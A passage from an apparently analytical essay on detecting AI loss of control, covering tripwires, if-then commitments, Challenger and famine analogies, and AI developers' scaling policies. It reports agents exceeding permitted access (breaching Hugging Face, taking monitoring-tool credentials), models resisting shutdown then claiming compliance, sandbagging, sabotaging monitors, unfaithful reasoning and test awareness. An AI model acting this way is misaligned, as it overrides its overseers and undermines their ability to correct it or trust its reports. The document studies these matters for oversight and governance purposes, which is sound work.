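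The score provided information that a plain measure of capability did not. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini scored higher on evasion and failed more often. Huang and colleagues also used the results to choose what to fix in one model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it only on the motives where it had scored badly and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. The failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability.

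It is less clear what the scenarios measure. In one, the model is told to hide a copy of a dangerous program before deleting the original. A model that obeys has done something harmful, but it may have no motive beyond following instructions. The researchers also built each scenario by combining one aspect from each factor. Some of the correlation therefore comes from testing the same tendencies twice, first in short tasks and then in long ones.

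Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are no substitute for real loss-of-control events and call for more realistic simulations. Another problem with multiplying is that the score could stay low while control failed. A model doesn't need to evade monitoring if nobody is watching, and people can gradually stop supervising a model that has no bad motives.

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, and no one knows what score would be dangerous. The official can't compare these scores with her 2% because they aren't probabilities, but she could use them to decide which models to examine first. To turn the score into a tripwire, somebody would have to record models' scores before release and then see which models caused incidents in ordinary use.

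### Models that recognise a test

Thresholds can give a model a reason to hide what it can do. In one task, Huang and colleagues check for this by giving a model a harmless test of ability twice, and telling it on one occasion that its developer won't deploy it if it scores above a certain level. A lower score on that occasion suggests that the model is holding back.

On average, the models scored 0.18 for this kind of underperformance and 0.21 for sabotaging monitors, but 0.71 for awareness of their situation. In the awareness tasks, the models had to identify their stage of development and find the monitoring program among a set of files. They scored much higher on recognising supervision than on acting against it, which is mildly reassuring. But these figures also come from tests, and the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

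Evaluation awareness does harm by lowering the detection rate. If half the failing models that would have set off the official's alarm recognise the test and behave well, detection falls from 90% to 45%. An alarm would still mean a 4.3% chance that control is failing, so she should still respond. But she would miss 55% of failures instead of 10%, and the total cost would rise from 149*C* to 374*C*. She should trust an alarm about as much as before, but be much less reassured when there isn't one.

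Researchers have often got around this by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's investigators relied on it to work out why agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the reasoning is not always honest or complete. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe shutdown tests in which models afterwards claimed to have complied, even as they described what they had done to prevent the shutdown. For Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers slipped hints into questions and selected the cases where a model had used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

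Models' reasoning may also become harder to read. IST's working group expects future models to do more of it internally instead of in words, and warns that one-off tests won't be enough for these models. A developer that plants forbidden actions to test its monitor could compare how many the monitor catches with and without access to the reasoning. If access raises the catch rate from 50% to 80% for one model but only from 50% to 55% for its successor, the developer has nearly lost a source of evidence. This loss deserves its own threshold, because it makes every other threshold that depends on reading the reasoning less reliable.

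### How long the 2026 incidents went unseen

Real incidents can also go unnoticed, even when the agents make little effort to hide. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier, on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

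OpenAI had been even slower to notice what agents were doing in the earlier training run. The New Indian Express reports that the agents got internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six weeks, and that the company noticed them only when they crashed the server. Later, agents obtained the credentials for the security monitoring tool on one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and an agent with that kind of access might be able to turn off the tool's alerts.

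The UK's AI Security Institute was much faster in its own test, isolating the machines within an hour of noticing something unusual.

The cost calculation should include delay, because an alarm that arrives after the damage counts as a miss. If the official's alarm eventually detects 90% of failures but only 30% in time to prevent harm, responding to it costs 449*C*, not much less than the 500*C* for never responding. A tripwire should therefore include a deadline for noticing a crossing. The main attack on Hugging Face took around five days to organise, so a weekly review could have missed all of it.

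On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test "super intelligence", their term for advanced AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies suggest planting decoys that only an agent outside its permitted area would touch. A fake password in a folder that no task requires is a good example, because legitimate activity would hardly ever trigger it. The agencies also recommend that organisations attack their own monitors to find the gaps, and have a shutdown policy for when monitors fail or someone tampers with them.

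### Duties to report

Even after a developer notices a crossing, the people who need to act on it may not hear about it. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced a new system for disclosing such cases. Two months later, and a few weeks after the event, it disclosed the case of the agent that had written scripts to copy outgoing email. The system is an improvement, but the company still decides what is concerning enough to disclose.

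Legal reporting rules limit that decision. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

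These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't cover the days or weeks before it notices. They also depend on what counts as an incident, and a definition that requires serious harm will produce few early warnings. Under California's law, loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face breach met neither description.

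The American agencies' definitions come closer to what a warning list needs. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The Hugging Face breach fits the first definition, and the unused email scripts probably fit the second. The agencies exclude actions caused by an attacker, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, which keeps ordinary hacking out of the count. Their definition is the broadest, but it has the least force because reporting under the guidance is voluntary.

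### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could notice what a developer misses or would rather not report, but they often get little time. According to the New Indian Express piece, the AI Security Institute's testing periods before a release have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. Five days is enough for automated tests, but not for a limit evaluation in which novices work in a laboratory. The team that investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI and had no access to the model, according to the same piece.

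The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is out of control, need stronger guardrails* reports that in September Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both backed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated support. An evaluator who is there all year can follow a measure as it changes and check that the monitors are running between inspections as well as during them.

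How much this helps will depend on the terms. Evaluators who see only the transcripts staff chose will share the staff's blind spots, so they need to sample the raw logs themselves. They also need to be free to report a crossing to a regulator without the company's permission. Publication is not a substitute because the company may redact what is published, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. Some secrecy is reasonable, since logs can contain trade secrets or details useful to attackers, but a regulator could receive them in confidence.

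Somebody should test the evaluators as well. A regulator could arrange for a few trusted employees to stage a harmless crossing, such as an agent using a planted password, and time how long the evaluators take to find it. If they need three weeks to find the kind of crossing that could do serious damage in five days, having them on site is not enough to catch it in time.

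## Committing in advance to a response

When an evaluator finds in time that an indicator has crossed its threshold, somebody still has to act on it. People usually act after a sudden disaster, but they can let a slow change continue for years without deciding to.

If the share of code reviewed by humans at the software firm fell steadily from 89% to 68% over the ten months it took to double output, it fell by about two percentage points a month. A manager will probably compare the latest figure with last month's, and a two-point drop doesn't seem worth an argument with the engineers. By the next month, she is used to the lower figure and compares the new one with that. Any response that would help, such as limiting how much code the agents can submit, has a large and immediate downside that no single month's drop seems to justify. She therefore never responds, even though she would have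 rejected a plan to leave a third of the code unreviewed if someone had proposed it at the start. If she had written down at the start that she would act at 80%, she would still be comparing each month's figure with the original 89%.

### How small signs add up

Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the official thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer's control over its agents is failing. Over two years she sees ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3. The first raises her estimate only to 6.4%, and she could reasonably say that it hardly matters. But the ten ratios multiply to 13.8, so together the signs should raise her estimate to 42%, whereas dismissing each one as it comes would leave it at 5%.

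If she had decided to act at 20%, the sixth sign would lead her to act, because it would raise her estimate from 16.3% to 20.3%. That sign would look no worse than the fifth, so without a threshold she would have no reason to act on that one in particular.

She has to check that the signs are independent and also count the ones that don't appear. A sign with a ratio of 1.3 might have a 65% chance of appearing if control is failing and 50% if it is sound, so its absence has a ratio of 0.7. If her list had 20 such signs and only ten appeared, her estimate should fall from 5% to 2%. If she counted only the ten that appeared, it would rise to 42% over the same two years. Writing the list beforehand helps her avoid both mistakes, because it gives her a record of what she was watching for.

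A commitment helps an official who treats small warning signs as no evidence, or who decides that 20% isn't so bad once her estimate reaches it. An official who updated perfectly wouldn't need one, because she would notice when her estimate reached 20% and act. The drawback is that a commitment ties an official to a decision she made when she knew less. It is still worth making if she expects the pressure on her judgement to grow faster than her knowledge.

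### What a binding commitment contains

If-then commitments are the best-known way for an AI developer to decide in advance how it will respond. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is that a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10%.

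The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this help. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. It would probably have to pause development when tests showed that the model was close to having the capability.

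Karnofsky hopes that people who disagree about the pace of AI can agree on such commitments. Those who expect the capability soon will expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off will expect to pay for little beyond testing. That makes agreement easier to reach but possibly harder to keep, because people who signed up expecting never to pay for the safeguards may be the first to object when they have to. Planning is a more dependable benefit, since a company that expects to cross the threshold in two years can work out how many security staff to hire by then.

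To bind anyone, a commitment needs an indicator, a threshold, someone to observe it, a response, a deadline and a rule for changing the terms. The software firm's might read:

> If, by the outside auditor's count, people reviewed fewer than 80% of the code changes that went into the product in any month, the company will within five working days halve the number of changes its agents may submit each day. The limit stays until the share reviewed has been above 85% for a full month. Only the board may change these terms, and it must publish its reasons. No change applies to a month in which the share has already fallen below 80%.

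Leaving out any of these parts gives the company a way to avoid acting. Without a deadline, it can study the problem indefinitely. Without a named observer, it can dispute the figure. Without a fixed response, it can decide after the threshold is crossed that it need do very little. Karnofsky points out that Google DeepMind's first framework lacked a fixed response. It listed a range of safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which ones a dangerous capability called for.

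A company can also meet the terms without fixing the problem. If humans must review more than 80% of changes, the easiest way to comply is to have staff click "approve" on changes they haven't read. The auditor could test the reviewers with planted faults, but the company could train them to spot the usual faults, so the auditor would have to keep inventing new ones.

Commitments may also draw attention and money away from dangers that nobody listed. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, and that today's commitments could look ill-conceived later. He answers in part that some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights, help against many dangers at once. A developer could also add an entry for unlisted events. For example, if two out of three named outsiders judged such an event to be as serious as a listed one, the company would have to treat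 it as a crossing. This entry would be less precise than the others, but it would give someone the authority to raise an unlisted danger.

Karnofsky himself doubts that this approach suits risks that build up over many relatively small incidents. He writes that they may be too hard to anticipate, and that people may do better to notice them and react. This seriously weakens the claim that commitments protect us from ignoring gradual change. He is probably right where nobody knows what to measure, as with much of gradual disempowerment. But people already measure how much code gets reviewed, so setting a threshold for it requires little foresight. Reacting also depends on noticing the change, and people may not notice it if they compare each month only with the last.

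He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation and outside audits will eventually have to back them. In the meantime, he would allow an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building a more capable model. That is more honest than a promise everybody expects the company to break. But if the company alone decides whether a rival is close, it can still release itself from the commitment. The record of developers' own commitments doesn't settle whether committing in advance is a sound idea, and other fields have tested it for much longer.

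### The shuttle's O-rings

The best-known example of a moving standard comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch these rings. When the gas began to damage them, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

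| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol didn't expect significant problems, and the basic design stayed |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring | Flights continued, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next one |
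| December 1982 to March 1983 | The second ring in a joint might not work as a backup | NASA waived its own rule requiring a reliable backup |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged two rings on one flight | Managers accepted the risk, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches of damage and a ring with 0.095 inches had held in the laboratory |
| April to July 1985 | Gas reached and damaged a backup ring | The project manager put a constraint on launches, then regularly waived it |

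For Challenger's last flight, the temperature at the joints was about 31°F. The coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this as the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept repeated departures from a standard as normal. Her 1996 book on the accident made the term popular, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In *System Effects*, Vaughan says that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, and she rejects the explanation that individuals hid it from their superiors. She says the signs were hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, the next would have less or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some damage was so unusual that nobody expected it to recur. Other damage became so common that it seemed to show the rocket was behaving as predicted. Reviewers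 relied on the conclusions of earlier reviews, so they confirmed the new standard instead of questioning it.

The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew, and this record reassured people more than it should have. Even if the joints had given every flight a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle would still have had a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was only weak evidence that the joints were safe. A developer whose agents have broken their restrictions 24 times without serious harm has similarly weak evidence that such violations are safe.

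Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flights to fix obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But it would not delay the schedule to thoroughly analyse an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. This fits the argument for advance commitment, because it suggests that the same organisation can handle sudden dangers and still miss gradual ones.

A written threshold is not enough on its own. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had a rule requiring a backup, which it waived, and a launch constraint imposed in July 1985. The Presidential Commission found that the project manager who imposed the constraint also repeatedly waived it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the head of the flight readiness review didn't know he had imposed or waived it. Someone responsible for the schedule shouldn't be able to waive a threshold, and every waiver should be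 reported to the people who make the final decision.

The safety staff couldn't easily have stepped in, because they depended on NASA for their authority and funding. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only infrequently. After the accident, the commission called for a safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and that the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the activities they were checking. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, having come to accept foam hitting it in flight. The programme manager told reporters a few days later that NASA had been "comfortable with it".

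These accidents show how an organisation can relax its standards, but not how often doing so leads to disaster. Investigators studied the O-rings and the foam because the shuttles were lost. Vaughan says there were anomalies on many parts on every mission, and nearly all of those missions returned safely. An organisation that has relaxed its standards may therefore be unlikely to have an accident soon. NASA could also return to its original specification that no gas should reach the rings. For many measures of AI agents, nobody has decided what level is safe, so the first figure anyone records may become the standard even if it is already bad.

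### Famine warnings and personal plans

Famine relief better shows what commitments add, because aid agencies have worked both with and without them. Forecasters began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in 2010, but large-scale funding arrived only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. An estimated 258,000 people died, many of them before the declaration. Donors had plenty of warnings but hadn't agreed which one should release the money, so in practice the famine itself was the trigger. Better triggers would have solved only part of the problem, because the armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the worst-hit area and had barred many aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism laws made others reluctant to work there.

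Agencies have since set up schemes that agree in advance on the forecast that will trigger action, the money and how it will be used. In Bangladesh in July 2020, a flood forecast passed a preset level, and the UN released money before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) compared families who received cash early with similar families who received none. The families who received it were less likely to go a whole day without eating. This is encouraging, but the study compared early cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the timing.

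A preset trigger can also be wrong. Malawi had an insurance policy that was supposed to pay out automatically in a severe drought, but when one struck in 2016, the policy didn't pay. Its model was based on a slower-maturing kind of maize than many farmers had planted, so it underestimated the damage. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, but months late. A commitment therefore needs a way to correct a trigger that fails to go off, as well as protection against people who want to loosen one that does.

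The famine evidence applies only partly to AI. Forecasters have decades of rainfall and harvest records, but nobody has a record of AI developers losing control. False alarms also do less harm in famine relief, because money that reaches a poor family before a flood that never comes still does some good, whereas halting a profitable AI system hurts the company that promised to do it. The relief schemes are therefore a better model for responses that cost the developer little. For example, a developer could set aside money now for an outside investigation, to be released automatically after the first unexplained case of an agent evading its monitor.

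Psychologists have studied if-then plans on a smaller scale. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans such as "if it is Monday at 7 a.m., I will go for a run". People with such a plan were more likely to achieve their goals than people who had only the goal. The average difference was 0.65 standard deviations, so if the results follow a bell curve, a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one.

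That is a large effect for so little effort, but these people wanted to reach their goals and had trouble getting started or remembering. The nearest equivalent in AI is an engineer on the night shift who has rehearsed "if this alert goes off, I revoke the agent's credentials". She wants to stop the agent, and the plan saves her from working out what to do at 3 a.m. A board that stands to lose a product launch remembers its promise but may not want to keep it. The study provides almost no evidence about whether a written plan would make the board keep it.

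### The fire-alarm debate

In AI safety, the argument about waiting for a clear signal goes back to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017). The essay begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

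Yudkowsky thinks people in the groups were afraid of looking foolish, and that each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. In his view, a fire alarm mainly solves this social problem. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will never have such an alarm. Whatever AI systems do next, somebody can say that the task was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that a machine could play great chess without much general intelligence. Experts may not see AGI coming either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years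 later he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered.

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about knowing when AGI is near, but its argument also applies to signs of losing control. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react but disputes the rest of his argument. In a filmed rerun of the experiment in which smoke enters a room, a fire alarm was ringing too, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. Grace thinks that real alarms mostly work because they wake people who are asleep or because someone in authority makes everyone leave. Groups usually deal with danger by talking. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell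 smoke, another person goes to look, and their concern grows or fades. Scientists and governments acted on the ozone hole and on early genetic engineering after concern built up gradually, without a single event that convinced everybody.

The two largely agree that no event will clearly mark the moment to act, which is the point that matters for a warning list. Grace adds that fire alarms don't occur naturally either, because people build them. She recommends choosing measurable benchmarks before the social pressure starts and getting authorities to agree on what precautions should follow. An official who writes an evacuation rule in advance doesn't look frightened, and neither do the people who later obey it. This is another argument for commitments, and it applies even when nobody misreads slow change, because an employee who sees the danger clearly may still find it easier to say "the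 rule requires us to stop" than "I'm scared".

The events of 2026 support parts of both essays. Experts still disagree over whether the Hugging Face breach was a loss of control or excessive persistence, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But American agencies issued guidance on such incidents within three months, and the heads of several AI companies backed permanent outside evaluators. Neither group waited for the experts to agree, which fits Grace's account better.

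### Learning from a crossing or explaining it away

Scott Alexander has described how danger signs can appear without causing much alarm when nobody has tied them to a response. He recalls that in 2010 it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its creators didn't want, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By September 2024, when he wrote *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* for Astral Codex Ten, AI systems had done all of these things and hardly anyone was frightened.

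Each case had a dull explanation. A research system from the Japanese company Sakana removed its own time limit, but it ran on a coding tool that tried to fix any error, and running out of time appeared as an error. OpenAI's o1 got around the restrictions on a hacking test, but the testers had accidentally made the target file unreachable and left part of their own system open. Alexander suspects that nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it. He imagines a future in which everyone knows AI systems try to escape and copy themselves, and people regard this as one more job for the cybersecurity team.

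He admits that he can't call this reaction wrong, and it often isn't. After the incidents of 2026, the official herself cut her likelihood ratio from 12 to 2 for an agent obtaining credentials without permission. She would say she had learned from experience, but NASA's managers would have said the same about the O-rings.

The two cases differ in the kind of evidence that changed the standard. The official relied partly on the AI Security Institute's test, in which people tried to stop the agents and succeeded. They could have failed, in which case her ratio should have gone up. NASA relied heavily on the shuttle's safe return, which was likely even if the joints were dangerous. Before anyone relaxes a threshold, they should have to name a test that could have shown the original threshold was right, and report the result. The threshold should stay if their only evidence is that nothing terrible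 has happened yet.

A developer that crosses a threshold and then decides the threshold was too strict may be right, since early thresholds are often guesses. But having just crossed it, the developer has a strong reason to reach that conclusion. If it must carry out the promised response first and can change the rule only for the future, it loses most of that reason. This can cause needless disruption when the threshold really was wrong, so the first response should usually be something the company can do unnecessarily without serious harm, such as suspending one group of agents for a week.

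A year in which no indicator trips can also mislead people. Suppose the official starts with a 5% estimate that control is failing, and her list would trip in 60% of years when it is and 10% of years when it isn't. After a year with no crossings, her estimate should fall to 2.3%. If the list would catch only 20% of failures, her estimate should fall only to 4.5%, so she has learned almost nothing from the quiet year. A developer that announces "no thresholds crossed this year" should therefore publish an estimate of how many failures its list would catch. It could start by counting how many of the incidents of 2026 would have tripped the list.

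## What developers did when thresholds were reached

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published lists of dangerous capabilities and what they would do if a model reached them. Models from all three companies have since reached some of these thresholds, or come so close that the company couldn't rule out that they had, so we can compare what each company wrote beforehand with what it did. The comparison is limited because each company wrote its own rules, judged its own test results and decided what to publish. We wouldn't know if a company crossed a threshold and didn't disclose it.

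### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. One of its thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed this threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

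Anthropic had promised to respond with a package of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company would make the model hard to misuse, even for people who kept trying, and protect its weights from criminals and terrorists. If the package wasn't ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place.

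Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model was able to help someone make a weapon, though it hadn't shown that it was. This is the clearest success in the record. Anthropic acted without a disaster forcing it to, and the rule for doubtful cases kept it from waiting for a better test. Anthropic (2026) later said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the policy made the safeguards a condition of release.

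However, Anthropic had narrowed the requirement just before applying it. Until 14 May, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that a dangerous user was more likely to get past the safeguards with a clever prompt than to obtain stolen weights, and that few employees could steal them.

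The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic must have been well into testing Opus 4 when it made the change. When a company decides a week before a deadline that part of the work is unnecessary, it may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has just run out of time.

Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it never had to act on its promise to pause. The episode shows that the company would adopt safeguards when the burden was manageable, and Anthropic described the burden in this case as reasonable.

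### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's general promise to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest requirements are now recommendations, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, still commits the company to delay in some circumstances, but only for a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will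 wait until its own safeguards match theirs. People probably worry most about a close race against careless competitors, and in that case Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops and the rest continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, the results didn't show whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company could respond to this uncertainty by adding safeguards, but it couldn't use ambiguous results to persuade rivals or governments to do the same.

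The higher safety levels might also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments Anthropic won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi is more critical, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

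Anthropic's standard clearly moved, but in a different way from NASA's. NASA's managers came to believe that the damage to the O-rings was acceptable. Anthropic accepts that its models may pose significant risks, and its policy requires it to say so when they do. It argues that the world wouldn't be safer if it alone stopped, which is a claim about its rivals rather than its models.

Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". That is partly to its credit, since a company should change a rule before the rule constrains it. But it means Anthropic dropped its promise because of a forecast. Earlier versions already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, and the rewrite turned that exception into the normal case.

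### How the research threshold changed

Anthropic's unusually detailed record of its revisions shows how one threshold changed as models got closer to it. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have needed stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3. Reaching that level would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. The company also dropped a fixed safety margin and extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six.

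By May 2025 Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. The lower was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the higher was a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The July 2026 version drops the lower threshold. The remaining one is reached when a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI helps double the pace of progress. Reaching the entry-level threshold had required a written argument that models pursuing the wrong goals wouldn't cause serious harm. A version of that requirement remains under a separate entry, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets.

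The July revision also narrowed the meaning of acceleration. If AI made research three times as fast as it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed so much that the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold. It says the threshold is meant to catch AI systems improving their successors faster and faster, and a steady pace suggests that this isn't happening. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

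METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before puts the company almost exactly at the threshold, with a margin of error that extends well above and below it. METR wasn't testing Anthropic's definition, which also requires that the trend seem likely to produce further acceleration. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. A crossing would make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted risk report and make the remaining promises to delay relevant.

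Anthropic also revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 the threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed it again, to the ability to replace the scarce expertise of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and said the new wording better tracked the danger. Two weeks later, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but hadn't crossed the threshold. That description seems closer to the 2025 wording than to the new one. The revision may still be an improvement, but its timing makes it hard to trust.

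Some of the changes strengthened the policy. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025. In April 2026 it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to demand outside review of a risk report. For the changes that loosened the policy, the changelog lists arguments and practical difficulties, but no test that could have shown the original rule was right.

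Anthropic now also publishes goals that it grades but doesn't treat as binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company met a goal it had set in February, to build an automated system that finds ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. It finished almost three months early. This is an achievement with a clear standard of success, but meeting a goal that a company chose because it expected to meet it doesn't show what the company would do when safety requires it to stop.

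### Precautionary ratings at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level. A model reaches one of the hacking levels if it cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for this level but not the level itself. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards, and it kept the model available.

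This is how a safety margin should work, and the named indicator seems to have prompted the response. But Google set no deadline or measure for "speeding up", so outsiders can't check whether it happened. Google also released the model in March, before publishing the technical report, so the public was using the model before outsiders could read about the alert.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a model with High hacking ability as one that can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI planned to treat each new model as though it might reach this level. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex with extra safeguards, the first model it treated as High for hacking. It had done the same for biology with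 ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

Precautionary ratings keep a company from arguing about an ambiguous test while a dangerous model is on sale. They are also less informative. If OpenAI would rate a model High whether or not it had the ability, the rating has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A developer could avoid this by publishing its estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

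### OpenAI's first Critical rating

OpenAI had already set a threshold for Critical hacking ability when it tested GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

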